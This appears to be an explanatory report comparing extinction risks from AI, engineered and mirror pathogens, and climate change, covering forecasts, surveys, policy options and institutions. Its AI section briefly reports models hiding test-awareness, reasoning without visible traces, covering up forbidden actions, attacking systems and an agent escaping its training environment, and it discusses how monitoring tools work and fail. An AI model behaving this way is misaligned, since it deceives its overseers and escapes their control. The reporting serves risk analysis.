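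In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree if they spent longer on one subject. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was evidently not the main reason they disagreed.

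The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The average is small partly because the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance. If an evaluator did find this, the sceptics' estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold, to 1%.

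The two groups gave similar estimates for the very long run. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and no result due by 2030 will show which one suits AI better.

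### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three standard tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

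The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. This suggests that the AI specialists did better partly because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, though the specialists in each field were different people.

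Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on extinction. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. For now, the results give no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The comparison used only 38 questions, so it could have missed a modest relationship, and more questions will be resolved in 2030.

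Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close for tests of programming and simple computer tasks. The only large error was on a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

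The tournament's wrong forecasts about AI should make the sceptics somewhat more worried, because they had assumed that AI would take centuries to displace humans. But the sceptics should not fully adopt the experts' estimate, because most of the disagreement was about what AI able to replace human labour would do. When the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that such AI had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

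### What AI researchers say

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

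Another randomly chosen group of respondents estimated the probability that people would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so this outcome cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. Different people answered each question, so the respondents were not contradicting themselves, but the result shows that a change of wording can double the figure and that a typical AI researcher does not have a precise probability in mind.

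The survey is now three years old, and most newer work is about when AI will reach certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who will make forecasts over three years. In June 2026 the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts about AI progress in the 2022 tournament, so they seem to have changed their views considerably. Estimating the probability of extinction from these dates would also require assumptions about what capable AI would do.

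### How the method affects the answer

The wording had a far larger effect on the public's estimates. The tournament's organisers recruited several hundred people online, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. Both figures are between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The organisers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, hundreds of thousands of times lower.

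Examples of rare events can improve a forecast. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But people may also just copy a small number from the list. When the organisers removed the lowest examples, several people picked the new lowest one. The second set of answers is therefore no more trustworthy than the first. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters, who should be harder to sway because they know more about the subject or are more used to probabilities. It is therefore not known how much of the experts' 3% depends on their having answered in percentages.

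Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to estimating these risks, because feedback is slow and early signs of distant outcomes are hard to find.

Beard, Rowe and Fox made a broader criticism in their 2020 review of methods ranging from mathematical models to surveys and individual opinion. They compared the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with small budgets, and usefulness for communication and policy. Their main complaint was that people who study existential risk often repeat figures from a poor application of a method when a better one exists. This fairly describes how Ord's table circulates. One person can produce such a table with few resources and readers remember it easily, but nobody else can repeat the reasoning that led from the evidence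 to "1 in 30". Carlsmith's multiplication at least lets readers see which step they disagree with, and the tournament recorded participants' reasons. All three still depend on judgements that may be wrong in ways that a single percentage does not show.

### Why the figures cannot be added or ranked

Ord's table ranks AI first, engineered pathogens second and climate change last, and it is consistent as a statement of one person's opinion. Figures from different sources are not directly comparable, because they measure different things. Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe over a century, the tournament's forecasters estimated the probability of fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100, and Grace and colleagues combined extinction with disempowerment. A ranking that took its AI figure from Grace and colleagues and its pathogen figure from the tournament would mostly reflect the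 difference in definitions.

Even within one survey, the median estimates for separate causes may not add up to the median for total risk. Suppose three people each see a 10% chance of extinction, but one attributes all of it to AI, one to a pathogen and one to warming. The median for each cause is zero, while the median total is 10%. This effect may explain some of the gap in the tournament, where the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, natural and engineered pathogens, and causes outside human control add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Warming, combinations of disasters or dangers that nobody named could also contribute to the gap.

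The threats also overlap. If an AI designs a virus that kills everyone, an AI specialist and a biologist may both count it in their estimates. Suppose the chance of extinction is 3% from AI and 1% from engineered pathogens, and half of the pathogen cases involve such an AI. The combined chance is then 3.5%, not 4%. Some of the biological specialists may have counted such cases. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of a release by an AI, which the questions about attacks by states and other groups did not clearly cover, or that they may not have considered how their answers related to each other.

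Indirect contributions to risk are hardest to account for with climate change. Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that warming causes an existential catastrophe, but discusses separately how it might make other catastrophes more likely. If warming were responsible for one-fiftieth of Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI, perhaps by causing a war in which governments rushed unsafe systems into use, that contribution would be 1 in 500. This is twice Ord's figure for climate change, but the table would list all of it under AI. To measure warming's full contribution, forecasters would have to estimate how much the total risk would fall if the warming stopped, and none of these surveys includes that estimate.

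## What can be done about each threat

Even with a reliable probability of extinction, deciding where to spend money would require knowing how much the spending could reduce each risk, because a large risk may be almost impossible to reduce while a small one may cost very little to remove.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

A group that gives career advice sets out one common way of choosing between problems in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*. Scale is how many people a problem affects, neglectedness is how few people already work on it, and solvability is how easily more work would lead to progress. Many writers call solvability "tractability" and define it as how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves. The three can then be multiplied:

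good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

80,000 Hours multiplies a 3% chance of extinction this century by 10 billion people, which gives 300 million expected deaths, or 3 million for each 1% of the problem. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose that doubling today's spending would solve 1% of the problem, so that 1% more spending solves 0.01% of it. If the world now spends $1 billion a year, an extra $10 million is a 1% increase, and it prevents:

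3,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 30,000 expected deaths

That is about $330 per death prevented. If the world already spent $100 billion, the same $10 million would increase spending by only 0.01% and prevent 300 expected deaths, at about $33,000 each.

The formula is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the inputs, and nobody has measured tractability for any extinction risk. The formula also works badly where effort brings no benefit until it reaches a threshold. Cutting emissions by a tenth brings a fair share of the benefit of cutting them all. But if nine out of ten capable laboratories refuse to make mirror bacteria, the remaining one can still make them.

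A rougher but more honest way to judge tractability is to compare the conditions that make a problem easier or harder to solve.

| | Climate change | Synthetic biology | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure progress? | Yes, from emissions and temperatures | Hardly, since success means that nothing happens | Ability fairly well, safety poorly |
| Who must cooperate? | Nearly every country in the end, but each cut helps | Every capable laboratory and government | A few companies now, many more later |
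| What does restraint cost? | A lot, but less each year | Very little for mirror bacteria, more for research on dangerous germs | Potentially a great deal |
| Are there chokepoints? | Few | DNA suppliers and research funders | Advanced chips |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Policies quickly, the carbon dioxide very slowly | Not once a germ has spread widely | Yes for present systems, perhaps not for a superintelligence |

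### Climate change

Of the three threats, climate change is the only one for which researchers can credibly quantify progress so far. In May 2026 Hausfather and colleagues estimated that policy and technology had lowered the expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. They subtracted the 2.8°C they expected under current policies from about 3.5°C, the average across the IPCC's scenarios that assume no further climate policy.

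The reduction is 1.7°C when measured from the retired scenario RCP8.5, but that scenario was a worst case rather than the likely future. Climate Action Tracker, a group that projects the effects of government policies, lowered its warming projection by 1°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. No calculation can settle the size of the reduction, because nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues point out that their starting scenarios already include some of the fall in clean energy prices since 2011, so the 0.7°C reduction may be slightly too low. But the final version of the current-policies scenario, released in July, projects 2.9°C of warming, which would lower the reduction to 0.6°C.

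The risk of extinction from climate change depends more on the chance of extreme warming than on expected warming. The typical no-policy scenario resembles the new High scenario, which has a somewhat more than one in ten chance of passing 4°C by 2100. Under current policies, the chance is about 3%. A modest fall in expected warming has therefore cut the chance of very strong warming this century by more than two-thirds.

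Credit is hard to divide between policy and technology because policy helped create the technology. Solar power is cheap because of American research from the 1950s to the 1970s, subsidies in Japan and Germany, and enormous Chinese investment. Cutting emissions costs less as prices fall, and one country's refusal to cut does not cancel the cuts made elsewhere. Governments can also undo progress. Hausfather and colleagues note that the Trump administration supports rolling back climate policy and requires some coal plants to stay open despite their high costs.

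China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions, so an agreement among them would achieve a lot. But warming continues until the world's net emissions reach zero, and nearly every country would have to help with that. People burn fuel from thousands of mines and wells in more than a billion vehicles, so emissions have no obvious chokepoint. Past emissions are also very hard to reverse. In 2024, machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which equals about eight seconds of the world's emissions.

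### DNA orders and a treaty without inspectors

Ten years without an engineered pandemic could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried to cause one, so biologists have to judge safeguards by testing them.

Companies that make DNA to order are the most promising place to stop engineered pathogens. Somebody who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would probably buy the pieces of DNA. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it, and the company can refuse it. Several large suppliers agreed on common rules in 2009, but most governments left screening voluntary, so a supplier could save money by skipping it.

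Tests so far show that screening can fail badly. In a 2024 study, Esvelt and two colleagues disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's developers then improved it, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They were able to do this before anyone exploited the flaw because friendly researchers found it first.

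Screening DNA orders helps most against people with little skill who want to copy a known germ. It helps much less against governments or expert teams that can make their own DNA, and these groups are the most able to design a germ worse than those found in nature.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids governments to develop such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. Verification is hard because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small hidden sample can be grown into a large stock. But without inspections, governments have to rely on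 intelligence agencies and trust.

### Preventing the first mirror bacterium

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a July RAND report, that prevention has to succeed before anyone makes the first mirror organism. Governments often adjust their rules as evidence comes in, or respond after an accident. The RAND team thinks that adjusting rules this way would offer little protection because there are few reliable warning signs, and that responding after an accident could be too late to prevent the harm.

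Mirror life would be dangerous no matter who made it, so Kalra and colleagues' strategy covers friendly laboratories as well as hostile ones. They want the United States to work with China first, sharing research and risk assessments, and then to build restraint among scientists at home, in allied countries and elsewhere. They reject secrecy as impractical and destabilising. They also want the United States to commit to not making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of making it. That commitment is sensible because a rival's mirror bacteria would be no less dangerous if America had its own.

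The report treats the experts' warning as reason enough to plan, without trying to settle whether mirror bacteria would spread. It may be too pessimistic about warning signs. Scientists would have to make many mirror components before they could build a living mirror cell, and outsiders could watch for these steps as long as laboratories kept publishing their work. A secret project would be much harder to detect, which is a good reason to build open collaboration early.

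Scientists would give up unusually little by not creating mirror bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) say in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that they know of nobody trying to create them. The clearest use of the bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules for medicine, but chemists can already make those molecules without a living cell. By contrast, when governments first discussed controlling nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1946, the weapons already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

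Research funders could also help prevent the creation of mirror bacteria. Scientists expect the first mirror bacterium to be at least ten years away, but Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might bring it sooner. Few funders could pay that much alone, so a promise by the largest ones not to fund its creation would help. As many funders as possible would have to join, because researchers could look for money elsewhere. Scientists still have to agree where useful work on mirror molecules ends and dangerous work begins.

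### What AI safety methods can do

If developers notice that a current AI system is misbehaving, they can retrain it or withdraw it from use. Noticing depends on the system's monitorability, which is how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute, many monitoring techniques are new, researchers do not understand their limits well, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

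One of those techniques is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Someone who reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss more of what leads to a model's actions than they would have with earlier models.

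Interpretability researchers instead study what happens inside the model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but that has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding out why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

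Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt numbers will be wrong, so training favours informative descriptions.

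Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is useful because a model may behave well only when observed. But the training rewards accurate numbers rather than true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

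Developers can find some hidden problems in an AI model, but they cannot yet show that it has none. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### A proposal to limit AI's abilities

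On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did.

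The proposal addresses the real problem that a careful company loses ground to careless ones. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its training environment, and the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Many people who build AI also want help with coordination. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at rival companies had asked the US government to help plan a slowdown. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

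Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Perplexity is:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the words that actually came next)

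If a model gives the next two words in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the "pretraining loss", because pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text.

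Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

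Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat, because a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater danger of models learning the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

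Kaplan works for a competitor, but Mowshowitz (2026) independently makes the same main criticism in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. Companies also divide text into words and parts of words differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful.

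In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time about half as fast as the best models did (plausible range 35 to 75%). If the pattern holds elsewhere, a limit could slow progress by about half at most. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on other ways to improve their models.

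A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since training needs advanced chips that few companies can make and that inspectors could count, unlike ideas. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit for it to have the same effect, and more and more companies could reach it.

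### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

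Climate change fits this pattern well, because industrial economies depended on coal and oil long before scientists understood the danger. But developing a substitute can partly undo the dilemma. Cheap solar power has made it easier to stop burning these fuels, so control has not simply become harder as the evidence has grown.

Nobody has made mirror bacteria yet, so the evidence about them is weak, but they are easy to control because nobody depends on them. The dilemma of whether to act early on weak evidence is less severe than usual here, since immunologists can test mirror molecules safely and a mistaken ban would do little harm. Engineered pathogens are harder to control because vaccine developers and other biologists already rely on the methods used to make them.

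Collingridge argued that as a technology matures, it becomes harder to control, but people learn more about its harms. AI fits the first part, since companies and governments are quickly coming to depend on it. It may not fit the second, because models are getting better at noticing tests and at reasoning without writing anything down. If that continues, AI could become harder to control while the evidence about each new model becomes less reliable.

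Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. This favours a pause over a release that might be permanent. For example, it favours a ban on mirror bacteria, because a government can lift the ban next year but cannot recall bacteria that have spread through the soil.

### What people spend

The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on the shift to cleaner energy, according to Hausfather and colleagues. Most of that pays for power plants, vehicles and other things that people would want anyway, so far less is spent to prevent a catastrophe. Very little of the total goes to research on extreme warming.

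There is no reliable figure for worldwide spending on protection against engineered pathogens. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing properly for all kinds of pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year, about a third of which was unfunded. The Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, according to Ord's *The Precipice*.

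Even a rough total for spending on AI safety would be misleading, because companies do not generally publish separate safety budgets and the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Climate change is clearly the least neglected of the three threats, but the figures are too poor to show by how much. Lack of money is also not always the obstacle. A promise not to build mirror bacteria, for example, costs almost nothing. A limit on AI could cost its makers a lot of money, but that loss would not appear in any safety budget.

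### Precaution and lost benefits

The precautionary argument is that people should not wait for proof of danger when a mistake could be enormous and permanent. Critics reply that restraint can do harm too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends limits on superintelligence but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Elsewhere, OpenAI lists new medicines, stronger infrastructure and solutions to old scientific problems among the possible benefits. AI might also help people design vaccines against an engineered pathogen, so delaying it could prolong another threat.

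Suppose, with an invented figure, that a year's delay in AI would cost a million lives through later cures. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than:

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

Many published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are far higher than that, but the comparison depends on how much the delay would reduce that risk, not on the total. If one company stopped while its rivals carried on, people would lose some of the benefits and might gain no safety. A delay that every leading company observed could reduce the risk much more, provided researchers used the time to improve safety methods.

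Precaution is easiest to justify for mirror bacteria, because people would give up little. For climate change, the case for it is strong where clean energy is already cheap, and weaker where expensive energy would leave poor people without electricity.

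## The research institutions built around each threat

Governments can take precautions only if somebody monitors the danger and somebody else is required to respond. Climate science has had both for decades, although a dispute between governments is now delaying its main reports. Biologists work under many safety rules, but no official body regularly assesses the worst cases. Much of what people know about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it.

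### Five markers of an established field

A subject is institutionalised when work on it would continue even if its founders lost interest. Five markers help show how far this has gone: whether governments have asked a body to assess the evidence regularly, whether they set aside public money for the research, whether researchers share methods so they can compare results, whether young scientists can make a career in the subject, and whether officials must act on the findings or at least respond to them.

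| | Climate change | Synthetic biology | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated assessment body | The IPCC, since 1988 | None for the worst cases | Two, both new |
| Dedicated public funding | Large, with little for extreme outcomes | Large for health, small for engineered and mirror organisms | Small beside company spending |
| Shared methods | Strong | Good for laboratory safety, weak for comparing risks | Developing quickly |
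| Career path | Long established | Established in biosafety, narrow elsewhere | Largely inside companies |
| Duty to act on findings | A review of progress every five years | Laboratory rules that vary by country | A few recent laws |

The markers measure how durable a field is, but researchers in a durable field can still reach wrong conclusions or study the wrong problems. Volunteers, rather than a government agency, worked out that mirror bacteria might be dangerous.

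### Climate change, from nine scientists to a world panel

By 1979 scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii for about 20 years, but temperature records did not yet show a clear trend. That summer nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess the evidence for the US National Academies, which advise the American government. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and 3°C is still the best estimate. Syukuro Manabe, who led the development of one of the climate models they used, later recalled doing the experiments "out of pure scientific curiosity", according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025).

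Governments had no obligation to act on the Charney report. In 1988 the UN's environment and weather agencies set up the IPCC. The General Assembly asked it to review the science, likely effects and possible responses, and to suggest what a climate treaty might contain. The IPCC does no research of its own; volunteer scientists assess published work. Governments approve each summary line by line, which makes the conclusions hard for them to disown later. In its own history, the IPCC says that its 1990 report played a decisive role in creating the UN climate convention and that its fifth assessment provided the scientific input to the Paris Agreement. The panel is not the best judge of its own influence, but both treaties did follow its reports.

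Climate modellers also compare their work through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which for four decades has asked modelling centres to run the same experiments with the same inputs. Each centre builds its model differently, so if two centres also used different emissions, nobody could tell why their results disagreed. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data to the current round. Every centre runs a standard set of simulations, and 40 specialised projects add experiments on particular questions, such as how ice sheets respond. Many of the models share code and could share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

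Under the Paris Agreement, governments must review their collective progress every five years and use the result to prepare new national pledges. The next review, called the "global stocktake", ends in late 2028, and governments have been arguing since 2024 about whether the IPCC should finish its three main volumes by then. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want it to, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The countries resisting say that a rushed schedule would weaken the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part. Their complaint has some basis, since the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, though several of them also have an obvious interest in selling or burning fossil fuels.

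In October governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the three IPCC volumes. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables then under discussion. Under all four, only the physical science volume would appear before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that all three volumes could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. On 4 December they postponed the choice until March.

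The IPCC's member governments agreed on a budget for 2027, without which its work might have stopped at the end of the month. The IPCC costs surprisingly little to run, because its authors work unpaid and other bodies pay for the research they assess. It depends on voluntary contributions, which have fallen, partly because the United States has stopped paying. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million (IPCC, 2026). Its reserves were 14.7 million at the start of this year and would last less than five years if the same shortfall continued. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, said the IPCC could continue, "but under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

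### The gap at the extreme end

By 2022, the IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues called for one that year, hoping it would prompt further research, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had done.

Governments decide which special reports the IPCC writes. Before a meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, some governments proposed one on irreversible changes and tipping points, according to Third World Network (2024). At the meeting, governments approved only the special report on cities that they had promised in the previous cycle.

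The seventh assessment gives a partial answer instead. For the first time, the volume on physical science will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely but very damaging events. In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international research, brought chapter authors and other experts to Paris to prepare for it. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026), the workshop report, recommends dropping the phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact". Participants objected that it suggests the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it low, when often nobody knows what it is. They preferred "high impact potential". The wording matters because a government that reads "low likelihood" may reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

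Participants also said the evidence is poor. Instruments have continuously measured the Atlantic's overturning current only since the 2000s, which is too short to distinguish a lasting decline from natural swings. Most satellite records of the ice sheets go back only to the 1990s. The most complete climate models do not yet represent how ice sheets and ocean currents affect each other, and they handle the sudden thaw of frozen ground badly or not at all.

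The new chapter will cover the physical half of what Kemp and colleagues called for. Its outline, which IPCC members approved (IPCC, 2025), includes thresholds, warning signs and the consequences for the climate. The volume on impacts has a chapter on risk that includes cascading and irreversible harm, but its outline does not mention state collapse or mass death. Tracing a failed harvest through an export ban to a war would require drawing on separate chapters about food, trade and individual regions. The Paris participants recognised this problem and asked for a framework to explain why one society absorbs a shock that sends another into self-reinforcing collapse, but nobody has yet built one.

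Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, objected that IPCC reports already overemphasised catastrophe. Their objection was mainly about very high emissions, so it applies little to research on how societies break down.

Newer public money is also going to the physical side. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £114 million, many times the IPCC's yearly budget, on an early warning system for tipping points. ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* describes 25 teams, some of which will place sensors on the Greenland ice sheet and in the ocean currents to its south. The project could greatly improve the short records that worried the Paris participants, although they cautioned that statistical warning signs still need testing and may depend on which years and variables researchers examine. No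 government has yet said how it would respond to a warning.

### Rules for biologists

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of the IPCC. Its members agreed only in 2022 to develop a way to regularly review scientific advances. Laboratories and the agencies that fund them created biologists' safety rules separately.

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume the work under strict conditions, with stronger physical barriers for riskier experiments. Their advice shaped the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. Universities set up committees to apply the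 guidelines, and officials relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

Asilomar is a good example of scientists restraining their own research, but its scope was narrow. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons. The resulting guidelines bind only institutions that receive American federal money, although many others follow them voluntarily.

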